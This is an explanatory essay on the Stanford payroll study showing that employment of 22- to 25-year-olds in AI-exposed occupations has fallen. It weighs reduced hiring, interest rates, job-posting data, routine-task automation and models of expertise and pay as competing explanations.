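# Why AI affects junior workers first: the explanations in the Stanford study of entry-level employment

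## What the Stanford study found and what needs explaining

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, economists have debated whether generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request, is changing who finds work. Much of the debate concerns people at the start of their careers, and one study of American payroll records has drawn particular attention. Three researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab wrote it: Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the lab; Bharat Chandar, a labour economist; and Ruyu Chen, who studies how firms adopt technology. They first circulated it in August 2025 and have revised it as new data arrived.

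Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of early-career workers (aged 22 to 25) in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as employment of people the same age in less-exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The title refers to the birds that miners once took underground because gas overcame them before it overcame people. The comparison suggests that young workers may be the first affected by a change that could later reach others.

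It is not obvious why employment should fall only for young workers, since a language model that can answer a customer's complaint or reconcile an account can do so whether the employee is 24 or 50. The study offers possible reasons, but it presents its findings as descriptive facts and does not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap between age groups.

### The payroll sample

The records come from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, whose client firms employ more than 26 million people. The study includes only full-time workers under 70 with positive earnings, at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This leaves between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Keeping the same firms throughout matters because ADP gains and loses clients, and a client's departure would otherwise look like a mass dismissal. For the years before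 ChatGPT, the study uses a smaller set of firms present since January 2018.

The main advantage of these data is their size. The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of about 60,000 households, includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in any month. Estimates for such a small group often swing by 20% or more from one month to the next.

But the sample does not represent the whole American economy. It leans towards large firms and towards manufacturing and wholesale trade, has few firms with under ten employees, and contains more highly exposed occupations than the national surveys do. It also includes only firms that survived. Total employment in the sample rose 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice the 3.1% growth of national nonfarm payrolls. The authors find a larger gap among young workers in the sample than in national surveys, and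 they warn against assuming that the gap is as large across the whole economy.

Job titles are another weak point. ADP's researchers assign each of more than 7,000 standardised titles to a government occupation code, but about 30% of the sample has no title. Where they can, Brynjolfsson and colleagues substitute the same worker's earlier or later occupation. With these substitutions, employment of early-career workers in the most exposed occupations is 12% below its November 2022 level; without them, it is 8% below. They conclude that the choice does not drive their findings, which is fair for the direction of the result but less so for its size.

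### How occupations get an exposure score

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could do or speed up. The study's main scores come from a 2024 paper in *Science* by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. They used GPT-4, a language model, to rate the tasks listed in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation involves. They checked the ratings against human judgements and combined them into one score per occupation. The Stanford study ranks occupations by score and divides them into quintiles. The examples below come from the largest occupations in each quintile.

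| Exposure quintile | Examples |
|---|---|
| First (least exposed) | Freight and warehouse labourers, housekeeping cleaners, home health aides, plumbers |
| Second | Nursing assistants, restaurant cooks, security guards, cashiers |
| Third | Registered nurses, retail salespersons, truck drivers, schoolteachers |
| Fourth | Sales managers, lawyers, financial analysts, graphic designers |
| Fifth (most exposed) | Chief executives, customer service representatives, accountants, software developers, receptionists |

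The exposure score measures what a model could do with an occupation's tasks, not whether anyone uses it that way, so a high score does not predict that a job will disappear. Chief executives, for example, are the largest occupation in the most exposed quintile, but their score does not imply that boards will soon replace them. The authors examine actual use separately, with data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. They also repeated the analysis with five other exposure measures, and on each of them employment of early-career workers in the most exposed quintile fell by 10 to 13%.

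### What the 19% measures

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of early-career workers fell about 11% in the two most exposed quintiles and grew about 10% in the other three. Exposed employment therefore stands at 0.89 of its starting level and less-exposed employment at 1.10. The shortfall is the distance between them, as a share of the level that exposed employment would have reached had it kept pace:

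1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

In an imaginary group of 1,000 early-career workers in November 2022, about 570 would have worked in the two most exposed quintiles, which held about 57% of this age group. An 11% fall takes the 570 down to about 507. The other 430 grow by 10% to 473, so the total falls only to 980, in line with the study's 1.9% decline for the age group as a whole. Had the exposed occupations also grown by 10%, they would have employed 627 people instead of 507. The 19% is that difference of 120 as a share of 627.

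About 63 of those 120 positions existed in 2022 and were later lost, and the other 57 were never created.

Neither the 19% nor the 11% is the share of young workers who lost their jobs. For the 11% figure, the authors compare the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed quintiles at two dates and do not follow individuals. By June 2026, about nine in ten of those who had been 22 to 25 in November 2022 were too old to count. The group shrinks whenever fewer people join it than leave or turn 26, and the authors attribute the gap mainly to reduced hiring.

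The benchmark is the employment of young people in warehouses, kitchens, hospitals and schools, which changes for its own reasons, so it doesn't show what would have happened without AI. If that employment had stayed flat since 2022 instead of growing, the same fall in exposed occupations would have produced a shortfall of 11%.

The headline numbers in earlier versions of the study are not directly comparable with the 19%. The August 2025 version, with data through July, reported a relative decline of 13%. With data through September, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, reported 16%. Both numbers came from regressions that adjust for firm-level shocks by comparing more- and less-exposed workers inside the same firm, so that a company-wide hiring freeze does not count as an effect of exposure. The 19% is not adjusted in this way. The same simpler measure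 gives 15% for the July 2025 data, so the like-for-like change over eleven months is from 15% to 19%.

The authors prefer the new headline because it requires no modelling choices, which is nearly true. It does require deciding where "more exposed" begins, but the line between the third and fourth quintiles is a natural place. Compared with the least exposed quintile, early-career employment growth was 1 percentage point lower in the third quintile, 15 points lower in the fourth and 18 points lower in the fifth.

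The change of headline also obscures a weaker within-firm estimate for the most exposed quintile. In August 2025 that estimate was −11.7 log points, a unit close to a percentage for changes this small. The authors have since corrected the way they match occupations to exposure scores and begun filling in missing job titles. With these changes, the same rules for choosing firms, and data through June 2026, the estimate is −5.3 log points, which chance could easily produce. The estimate for the fourth quintile has not weakened. It was −10.5 and is now −12.8. The simple gap has widened, but part of the evidence adjusted for firm-wide changes has become less secure, so it would be misleading to read 13%, 16% and 19% as a single rising trend.

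### The pattern by age

For each age group, Brynjolfsson and colleagues subtract employment growth in the least exposed quintile of occupations from growth in the most exposed quintile. The table gives this difference in percentage points for November 2022 to June 2026, without adjusting for other characteristics of the occupations. The brackets show the standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. An estimate within about two standard errors of zero may be due to chance.

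| Age group | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| 26–30 | −4.8 (3.3) | −7.4 (2.8) |
| 31–34 | −1.4 (3.0) | −3.0 (2.8) |
| 35–40 | +0.1 (3.1) | −3.2 (2.6) |
| 41–49 | +3.1 (3.2) | +1.7 (2.4) |
| 50 and over | −0.9 (2.9) | −1.7 (2.3) |

The gap among 22- to 25-year-olds is more than twice that of any other age group. Workers aged 26 to 30 also show a gap, which is 7.4 points in the larger set of firms and too large to dismiss as chance. Only from the early thirties is the gap indistinguishable from chance. An explanation based on a person's first job has to account for the gap after age 25, which fits more easily with an explanation based on experience built up over several years.

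Little of the shortfall among young workers is visible in the economy as a whole. Employment rose by about 6% across the whole sample over the period and by about 4% in the most exposed quintile, which the study describes as possibly a mild slowdown. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles, it grew by about 10%. Early-career workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a steep fall among them barely changes the total. The study's first finding is that there is no sign of widespread job displacement from AI, and any explanation of the young workers' shortfall has to be compatible with it. If AI were simply making exposed occupations obsolete, employment in them would be expected to fall at every age, which has not happened.

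The decline among young workers is broad but not universal. About 30% of occupations in the most exposed quintile employed more young workers in June 2026 than in November 2022, compared with about 60% in the least exposed quintile. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell in every region, by about 21% in the West and about 7% in the South. It also fell more steeply for young women than for young men.

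Pay has changed much less than employment. Base salary trends differ little by age or exposure to AI, but base salary excludes bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in the well-paid occupations where exposure is highest.

### What the records leave out

Two limits of the data bear on every explanation of the age pattern.

The study uses workers' ages in ADP's records as a stand-in for seniority. This usually works, since most 23-year-olds are juniors. But the study counts a 40-year-old who has just retrained as a programmer as experienced, and a lawyer who qualifies at 26 is already too old for its early-career group. Strictly, the finding is about young workers, and extending it to junior workers is a reasonable inference.

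The exposure scores limit the study's conclusions further because everyone in an occupation receives the same score. A trainee accountant who matches invoices and a senior colleague who advises clients on an acquisition count as equally exposed. Juniors may well do more of the work that a language model can take over, and several of the leading explanations assume they do, but the payroll data do not record individual tasks and so cannot test this directly. The data show that employment diverged by age within groups of equally exposed occupations. Evidence of how junior and senior work differs has to come from other sources.

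Each quintile also covers many occupations, and people of different ages hold different jobs within it. For example, few chief executives are 24, but many receptionists and customer service agents are. Part of the contrast between age groups could reflect this mix of occupations. The mix probably doesn't explain all of it, because the study also finds declines among early-career workers when it looks at software development and customer support individually.

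### How the authors and the press explained it

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen published a short note, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), with the revised paper on 12 August 2026. The note stresses a distinction between kinds of knowledge. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge set down in textbooks and procedures, and has risen among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. They regard this as consistent with generative AI being good at reproducing what people have already written down. The paper itself adds that AI may be taking over the "checkable, process-intensive tasks that historically justified entry-level headcount", while experienced staff get more done with its help. It presents both ideas as possibilities.

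The authors write in their note that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is responsible at all. As evidence that AI plays a role, they point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and that the declines are steepest where people use AI to carry out tasks outright. Exposed occupations had also given back their relative gains from the pandemic by late 2022, so the later fall is more than a return to normal. They also acknowledge two serious reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks once they account for education, and exposed and less-exposed occupations were already moving apart at times before generative AI spread. Their lab, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, now updates the main results every month on its *Canaries dashboard*.

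Press coverage that month mostly repeated the account of reduced hiring, but not always with accurate numbers. The summary of iMagazine's Polish article *Zwijanie drabiny* ("rolling up the ladder", 2026) reported a 19% drop in young people's employment in occupations affected by AI, when the drop was about 11%. It also described algorithms as blocking the way into the labour market, a causal claim that the Stanford researchers decline to make. *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds*, from the Cypriot outlet Politis, correctly reported that companies were hiring fewer young workers rather than laying off large numbers of staff, but it gave the estimate in the study's previous version as 15%. That version, which used data through July 2025, gave 13%, and the 15% is a later recalculation.

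The fullest explanation came from *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu. 冷眸 states explicitly that the figure does not mean AI cost 19% of young people their jobs. The essay describes companies quietly hiring fewer graduates. A company that used to recruit five now recruits three, or cancels its campus recruitment, and keeps the older employees who know how the organisation works. Meanwhile, AI takes over searches, first drafts and spreadsheets, the low-risk work through which newcomers used to develop judgement. 冷眸 argues that employers notice AI can do this work but forget that people need the practice. This is a persuasive account of how entry-level jobs might disappear, but it goes well beyond the payroll records, which contain no information on tasks, training or employers' motives.

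Other observers doubt that AI is the main cause. In June, two months before the revision, Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google attributed the original findings to interest rates. It also reported that other critics attributed them to overhiring by technology firms, distortions from remote work or noise left over from the pandemic.

### The candidate explanations

These accounts and the research behind them yield seven candidate explanations. They are not exclusive, and several could hold at once.

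- Firms may be economising by leaving vacancies unfilled, which hurts people who still need a first job more than people who already have one.
- Employers may have hired beginners largely to do routine tasks that are easy to check, and a language model can now do many of these.
- Junior staff may do more of the work that AI carries out by itself, and experienced staff more of the work in which AI assists a person.
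- Language models may reproduce codified knowledge, which is written down and taught in courses, better than tacit knowledge, which comes with practice and which beginners have had little time to acquire.
- AI may raise the output of experienced workers by more than that of beginners, so that a firm gains less from adding a junior to the team.
- Simple work may have been the way juniors paid for their training, in which case a firm that hands this work to a machine loses much of its reason to train them.
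- The cause may lie largely outside AI, in higher interest rates, the end of a hiring boom in technology, remote work or the damage that the pandemic did to schooling.

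## Fewer young people hired, rather than more dismissed

The number of young people in an occupation can fall because employers dismiss them or because employers stop replacing those who leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish the two by calculating a hiring rate and a separation rate for each age group and exposure quintile. The hiring rate is the number of workers who joined firms over a year, divided by the group's headcount a year earlier. The separation rate is the number who left, divided by the same headcount.

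The Stanford study's fourth finding is that the shortfall in young workers comes from hiring. Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have both fallen across age groups and levels of exposure. Among early-career workers, a gap in hiring opened between the most and least exposed occupations, while the separation rate fell at least as much in the most exposed as in the least. If employers had been replacing young staff with software, exposed workers should have been leaving at a higher rate than their peers. Young workers can also drop out of the group without leaving their firm, by turning 26 or by moving to an occupation in another exposure quintile, but neither became noticeably more common.

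The separation rate counts everyone who leaves a job, whether they quit or lose it. Fewer people quit when other jobs are scarce, so a fall in resignations could offset a rise in dismissals in the total. The Stanford study cites suggestive evidence from California of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed workers with degrees. Its data show that young people are not leaving exposed jobs at a higher rate overall, but some could still have lost a job to AI.

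The Stanford researchers also warn that hiring and separations affect each other. When fewer people quit, firms have fewer vacancies to fill, so hiring falls even if no firm decides to cut it. This alone cannot shrink a workforce, because the workers who would have quit are still employed. Caution is also needed because hiring and separations already differed by AI exposure during the pandemic, when hiring fell less in exposed occupations and separations fell more. Both rates had largely recovered by 2022.

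### How a cut in hiring shrinks the youngest group

A hypothetical example shows why less hiring reduces the number of young workers so quickly. Suppose an occupation employs 100 people aged 22 to 25. Each year 25% of them turn 26 and another 15% leave their firms, so employers have to hire 40 people a year to keep the group at 100. Employers then cut hiring by a quarter, to 30 a year, and dismiss nobody. In the first year 40 people leave the group and 30 join, which leaves 90. In the second year 36 leave and 30 join, which leaves 84. The group eventually settles at 75, because 40% of 75 is 30, the number hired each year.

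The same occupation also employs 100 people in their forties. Each year, ten of them turn 50 and eight leave their firms. Ten existing employees turn 40 and join the group, and employers hire eight people from outside. If employers make the same one-quarter cut in hiring, they hire six people instead of eight.

| Invented example | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
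| Aged 22–25 | 100 | 90 | 84 | 80 |
| In their forties | 100 | 98 | 96 | 95 |

Employers cut hiring by the same proportion for both groups, yet after three years the young group has lost 20% and the older group 5%. All of the young group's newcomers came through hiring, while most of the older group's came through birthdays. (Real employers also have some staff who turn 22 on the job, which softens the effect.)

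If dismissals had brought the young group down to 75, with hiring still at 40 a year, the share leaving their firms would have risen from 15% to about 28%. An increase that large would be easy to see in the separation rate.

The example also suggests that part of the smaller gap among workers aged 26 to 30 may come from the earlier fall in hiring. Someone whom no firm hired at 23 is still missing from the payroll at 27, unless they found a similar job in the meantime. If this explanation is right, the gap should reach workers in their early thirties within a few years.

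### The "low hire, low fire" labour market

Any general slowdown in hiring would shrink the youngest group first, whether or not AI caused it, and the United States has had one. In September 2025, Jerome Powell, as chair of the Federal Reserve, spoke of a "low-firing, low-hiring environment". The St. Louis Fed's *The Effects of a “Low-Fire, Low-Hire” Economy on Workers* (2026) starts from that remark.

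The economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens apply the idea to young people in the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026). Firms that struggled to find staff after the pandemic are keeping their workers but have become cautious about hiring more. This protects people who already have jobs, but those looking for their first job depend on new vacancies, which have declined since April 2023 while layoffs have stayed low.

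Their follow-up, the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), reports that the share of 18- to 24-year-olds with a job fell by 2.2 percentage points between April 2023 and December 2025, while the share among people aged 25 to 64 rose slightly. Rodgers and Kassens use household survey data and measures of labour demand that vary by state and month to estimate how much five economic changes contributed to this. They attribute most of the young people's decline to falling job openings. Rising demand for workers with AI skills accounts for about 45% of the decline, in their view because it raises the requirements for entry-level jobs.

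They conclude that the business cycle is the main force, but their method cannot establish this. If a firm does not advertise a position because a language model now does the work, their analysis counts the missing advertisement as weak labour demand. Their AI measure counts postings that ask for AI skills and, as they acknowledge, does not capture whether firms use AI to automate jobs. The estimates also leave much unexplained. For recent college graduates, the five factors together predict a fall of about 1.1 percentage points in the share with a job, but the actual fall was 3.2.

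The slowdown also affected new entrants unevenly. The share with a job rose by 0.8 percentage points among those with no more than a high school diploma, but fell by 6.3 points among Black entrants with the same schooling.

During the "low hire" years, employment of young people fell in exposed occupations but grew in less-exposed ones. A general slowdown explains why young workers suffer more than older ones, but not why young workers' employment differed between occupations. The business cycle could account for the Stanford pattern only if hiring slowed more in the exposed occupations, or if young people in those occupations depend more on hiring.

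### Advertisements for junior and senior staff

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that hiring did slow more in occupations more exposed to AI, but too early for AI to be the cause. They attribute the slowdown to rising interest rates. They analysed more than 238 million American job postings from September 2019 to August 2025, using the same exposure scores as the Stanford study. Postings in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November, and fell sharply for the rest of the year.

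They attribute the fall in employment after November 2022 to the earlier fall in job postings. Headcount follows postings with a delay because a group shrinks only as people leave and nobody replaces them. They point out that almost half of the decline in young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened by June 2023. Companies across the country are unlikely to have reorganised their staffing around a chatbot in about six months.

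Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an extreme case of the ageing effect, in which an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and employers hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year. Everyone turns a year older and no 22-year-olds arrive. The group aged 22 to 25 loses one of its four year-groups, or 25%, while every other age group stays the same size.

They also find that junior and senior job postings in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and that junior postings stabilised sooner. If employers had turned against beginners in particular, junior postings should have fallen further.

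The parallel fall in junior and senior postings is good evidence that employers had not simply stopped wanting beginners, at least up to the summer of 2025. It is weaker evidence against a role for AI. If AI had reduced the need for new staff at every level, junior and senior postings would also have fallen together, and employment would still have dropped mostly among the young, largely because their numbers depend more on new hiring. This could happen even if junior work were not especially easy to automate.

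The payroll data only partly fit an equal cut in hiring at all levels. Such a cut should also leave a small shortfall among older workers in exposed occupations, perhaps around the 5% in the invented example. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a gap for ages 35 to 40 that is compatible with a loss of that size, but their estimate for ages 41 to 49 is slightly positive and does not fit. An equal cut could therefore explain much of the difference between age groups, but probably not all of it.

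Postings are also an imperfect guide to hiring. One advertisement may fill a dozen graduate places or none, and the Stanford study notes that generative AI may lead employers to post jobs they have less intention of filling. Figures on actual hiring look somewhat worse for beginners. Iscenko and Curto Millet themselves cite LinkedIn data from July 2025 showing entry-level hiring 23% below its pre-pandemic level and overall hiring 18% below. Those figures cover the whole labour market, though, not just exposed occupations.

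Counting advertisements also misses changes in the work they describe. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to classify the tasks listed in about 9.4 million American postings from January 2021 to June 2025 by whether generative AI could speed them up. From the third quarter of 2023, employers were asking for less of this work than before. The change began earlier for senior positions, and about 71% of it came from advertising a different mix of jobs. Employers also rewrote the tasks within similar jobs more for junior positions than for senior ones. Junior and senior postings may therefore fall in parallel even though the work they describe is changing in different ways. The earlier change in senior positions fits poorly with any account in which firms adapted to AI from the bottom up.

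### How the Stanford authors reply

Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider a version of the objection in which hiring slowed equally across occupations. Exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, so more of the people in them start work at 22 or later. Many people in less-exposed jobs start at 18 and are already employed when they turn 22. The number of early-career workers in exposed occupations therefore depends more on new hiring, so the same slowdown would reduce it more.

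The researchers respond by looking at groups where this difference is small. Employment in more- and less-exposed jobs also diverged among 18- to 21-year-olds, few of whom have had time to finish a degree, although this sample is smaller and its numbers vary more. A similar gap appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, and there it extends to workers as old as 30. This convincingly answers the point about degrees, since late entry after college cannot explain a gap among people who mostly did not go.

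The authors add that firms cut their hiring of exposed young workers below the rate needed to replace those who move on, but did not do so for other types of workers. This largely restates the 11% decline, though it does rule out a milder reading, in which exposed occupations still hired enough young people to keep their numbers steady and only grew more slowly than other occupations.

Together, the replies make it unlikely that an equal hiring freeze across the economy produced the gap, but they do not show why hiring fell more in exposed occupations. A shock unrelated to AI that mainly affected office work could have reduced hiring there for both graduates and non-graduates, producing the same payroll flows.

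The timing may help to separate the effect of AI from other causes. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal conclude that entry-level hiring in exposed occupations clearly fell around 2022. They think other causes plausibly drove the early decline, because language models could do little then. They find a direct effect of AI more plausible from 2024, when the models had improved and more firms used them. They also note that when the Stanford researchers added controls to an earlier version of their study, the declines among entry-level workers did not become notable until 2024. This division seems reasonable, and it means that evidence against an effect of AI in 2022 is little guide to its effect in 2026.

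### Jobs that nobody was hired to do

A hiring slowdown is harder to see than a wave of layoffs because companies don't announce the jobs they decide not to open. According to the SIEPR brief, human resources executives say that AI's effects are more evident in merged roles and "hiring avoidance" than in dismissals.

This can also fail to show up in unemployment figures for each occupation, because government statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job. The same brief reports a slightly smaller rise in unemployment since 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed fifth (0.85 points), but neither figure includes graduates who have never had a job.

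One way round the problem is to compare employment with its earlier trend. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research organisation, did this in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report produced with RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, some 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from workers never being hired, rather than from layoffs.

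The total depends heavily on the benchmark. An earlier estimate by Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, was roughly twice as high. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* projected forward the growth of 2015 to 2019, when white-collar employment rose by a steady 1.9% a year. The newer estimate uses a period that includes the 2008 financial crisis and its aftermath, and it appears to cover a narrower set of jobs. Neither number measures the effect of AI. The new report's subtitle begins "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", but the researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

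Irwin and Brown do not break down the missing jobs by age, so their figures do not show that young people would have filled them. The report's evidence on entry-level postings is more directly relevant to beginners. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. That is a modest shift, equivalent to a share of 20% falling to between 18.4% and 19.4%. It need not contradict the parallel decline that Iscenko and Curto Millet found, because their data end in August 2025. Employers may have cut junior and senior recruitment together for three years, and those that use AI most may have begun to favour experienced applicants only after that.

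## Routine tasks as the reason for hiring beginners

The youngest group shrank because hiring fell. One explanation for why employers in exposed occupations wanted fewer beginners is that AI can do some of the routine tasks beginners were hired for. Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. An accounting firm, for example, needs people to match invoices to payments and people to judge whether a client is reporting its finances honestly. It gives newcomers the invoices because the work follows a set procedure and a colleague can quickly spot a mistake. If a language model can match the invoices, the firm has less reason to recruit newcomers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe such tasks as ones that "historically justified entry-level headcount".

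Routine tasks can explain the shortfall only if beginners do more of the standard, easily checked tasks than their older colleagues, and AI is better at those tasks than at the rest. The explanation also requires firms to respond by hiring fewer beginners, rather than by giving them harder work or using the savings to take on more business.

### How the division of work produces an age gap

Suppose a team has four juniors and four seniors, who each work 40 hours a week. Each junior spends 32 hours on routine tasks and 8 on tasks that need judgement, and each senior does the reverse. AI then takes over half of everyone's routine work, while the team's workload stays the same.

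| Invented team | Each junior | Each senior |
|---|---|---|
| Routine hours before | 32 | 8 |
| Judgement hours before | 8 | 32 |
| Routine hours after | 16 | 4 |
| Total hours after | 24 | 36 |
| Staff needed, out of four | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The team needs 40% fewer juniors but only 10% fewer seniors. If everyone had split their time evenly between the two kinds of task, the need for both would have fallen by 25%. The gap therefore comes entirely from how the team divides its work. The Stanford study's exposure scores would not show this difference because they apply to whole occupations.

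Somebody also has to check what the AI produces. If each automated hour requires 15 minutes of a senior's time, the 80 automated hours create 20 hours of checking, and the team needs 4.1 seniors, slightly more than it started with. This could help explain why employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations has held up. The savings depend on beginners' tasks being easy to check, because automating a task saves no time if checking it takes as long as doing it.

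The number of juniors need not fall if cheaper work attracts more customers. If the team's workload grew by two-thirds, it would need all four juniors again and six seniors, not counting the checking. The explanation therefore assumes that demand grows too slowly to make up for the hours saved.

### Whether junior work is easier to automate

The British civil service provides direct evidence on tasks by rank, which the payroll records lack, and this evidence gives the explanation little support. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025, revised August 2026) used a language model to extract 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job advertisements. Eight models then estimated how much of each task current AI could perform. The average was 36%, and it varied little across grades, from 30% to 37%, but much more across professions, from 31%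 to 48%. In the invented team, by contrast, AI replaces 40% of a junior's hours and 10% of a senior's.

The civil service may be a poor guide to software companies or banks, though, because its junior grades include frontline services as well as office administration. The models' scores also varied most for clerical tasks in junior posts. About half the models scored these tasks near zero and the other half scored them high, depending on whether they treated the tasks as requiring a person to be present, so the averages for junior grades are particularly uncertain. The scores also measure whether AI could do a task, not how easily a colleague could check the result.

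Ledingham and colleagues asked a language model to redesign 80 highly exposed teams, each with one post fewer. The model cut junior and middle-grade posts. This is weak evidence of what employers would do, because the researchers told the model to favour the role whose work looked most suited to AI when choosing which post to cut, and its choices may reflect a common assumption about junior work. When the model redesigned individual jobs without cutting posts, it replaced only 12% of the original tasks, and two-thirds of the new tasks involved reviewing AI output. Employers could likewise change what beginners do instead of hiring fewer of them.

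The American job advertisements discussed in the previous section fit the explanation somewhat better, since employers rewrote junior positions more than senior ones. However, the shift away from tasks that AI can speed up began with senior positions. There is less evidence that beginners do the most automatable work than the idea's popularity suggests.

### An experiment with German managers

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) provides better evidence that managers see standard tasks as work for AI. Rost and Stephany added an experiment to a regular business survey sent to chief executives of German firms in manufacturing and the information economy. 1,435 firms answered the survey between June and August 2026.

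Every questionnaire described a lasting need for extra capacity in work that entry-level employees typically do, but the type of work was randomly assigned. For 730 firms, the tasks were standardised and clearly structured, such as data maintenance, simple research and recurring customer enquiries. For the other 705, the tasks required professional judgement, knowledge of the context and independent problem-solving, such as interpreting information and preparing individual recommendations. Managers then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring another entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

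The average rating for standardised tasks was 3.2. For complex tasks it was 0.54 points lower, after adjusting for the characteristics of firms and respondents. Managers also rated human review as slightly more important when the tasks were complex, an increase of 0.15 points from an already high 4.3 out of 5. Each firm received its version at random, so the differences show the effect of the task description.

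This supports the idea that AI competes with beginners mainly for standard work, rather than for every kind of task. But the type of task only moved the average rating from just above the middle of the scale to just below it, and accounted for about 4% of the variation in answers. Experience with AI seems to matter about as much. Firms that used two more of the six kinds of AI application on the questionnaire gave ratings about half a point higher, although this is a correlation, not an experimental result.

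The experiment also did not test whether beginners do more standard work than their experienced colleagues, because both versions described entry-level tasks. The managers were responding to a hypothetical case and did not have to consider wages, the cost of the software or the quality of applicants.

Before presenting the scenario, Rost and Stephany asked how AI would affect each firm's hiring over the next two years. Most managers expected no effect.

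| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level employees | Experienced employees |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31% | 25% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 6% | 10% |

The researchers had predicted that managers would expect to increase their hiring of experienced workers, but on balance managers expected to reduce it. The expected decline for both groups, larger for beginners, matches the example of the invented team before checking is taken into account, though the difference between the groups is modest. Among managers whose revenue was falling and who expected it to fall again, 42% said AI would reduce entry-level hiring, compared with 29% of those with mixed or stable revenue. Some managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

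### What automation should do to pay

Pay offers another way to test the explanation. If firms need less of what beginners do, one might expect beginners' pay to fall along with their numbers. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks a machine takes over. They use "expertise" to mean the ability to do a particular task, which may take years of training or almost none.

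Their model ranks workers and tasks on the same scale. A worker with expertise *e* can do a task of difficulty *t* only if *e* ≥ *t*. To work in an occupation, a person must be able to do every task in it that machines do not do. Automating the hardest tasks lets more people do the job, so employment rises and competition from the new entrants pushes pay down. Automating the simple tasks leaves harder work that fewer people qualify for, so employment falls and pay rises.

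Two clerical occupations illustrate the difference. Computers took over many routine tasks in both between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks mostly lost simple bookkeeping and kept the work of resolving problems. Inventory clerks lost the more skilled parts of their job, such as calculating prices, and kept counting and stocking.

| Changes from 1980 to 2018 | Employment | Typical hourly pay, adjusted for inflation |
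|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson find the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measure expertise indirectly, by how specialised the vocabulary in a task's description is, but the measure does predict pay. They also acknowledge another possible reason for the decline in accounting clerks, which is that employers needed fewer because each clerk could do more.

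Research on AI offers some support for their argument. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), Klein Teeselink and Carey studied job postings in 39 countries and found slightly higher wages after ChatGPT's launch in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks.

The model is harder to apply to beginners because it assumes that everyone in an occupation does the same tasks, while the entry-level explanation depends on juniors and seniors doing different ones. One solution is to treat junior and senior posts as separate jobs. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of basic coding, which is simple work for a senior software engineer but specialised expertise for a junior developer. Automating it should raise seniors' pay and lower juniors' pay.

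But it should also open junior jobs to more people and so increase employment in them, whereas employment fell in the Stanford data. The model can explain that decline only by a separate effect that Autor and Thompson also describe, in which a job that loses tasks needs fewer workers. For beginners, this effect would have to outweigh the easier entry. Both effects should lower beginners' pay.

### What has happened to pay

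The Stanford study's sixth fact is that base pay followed similar trends in jobs more and less exposed to AI. Its payroll data do not show a clear fall in beginners' pay.

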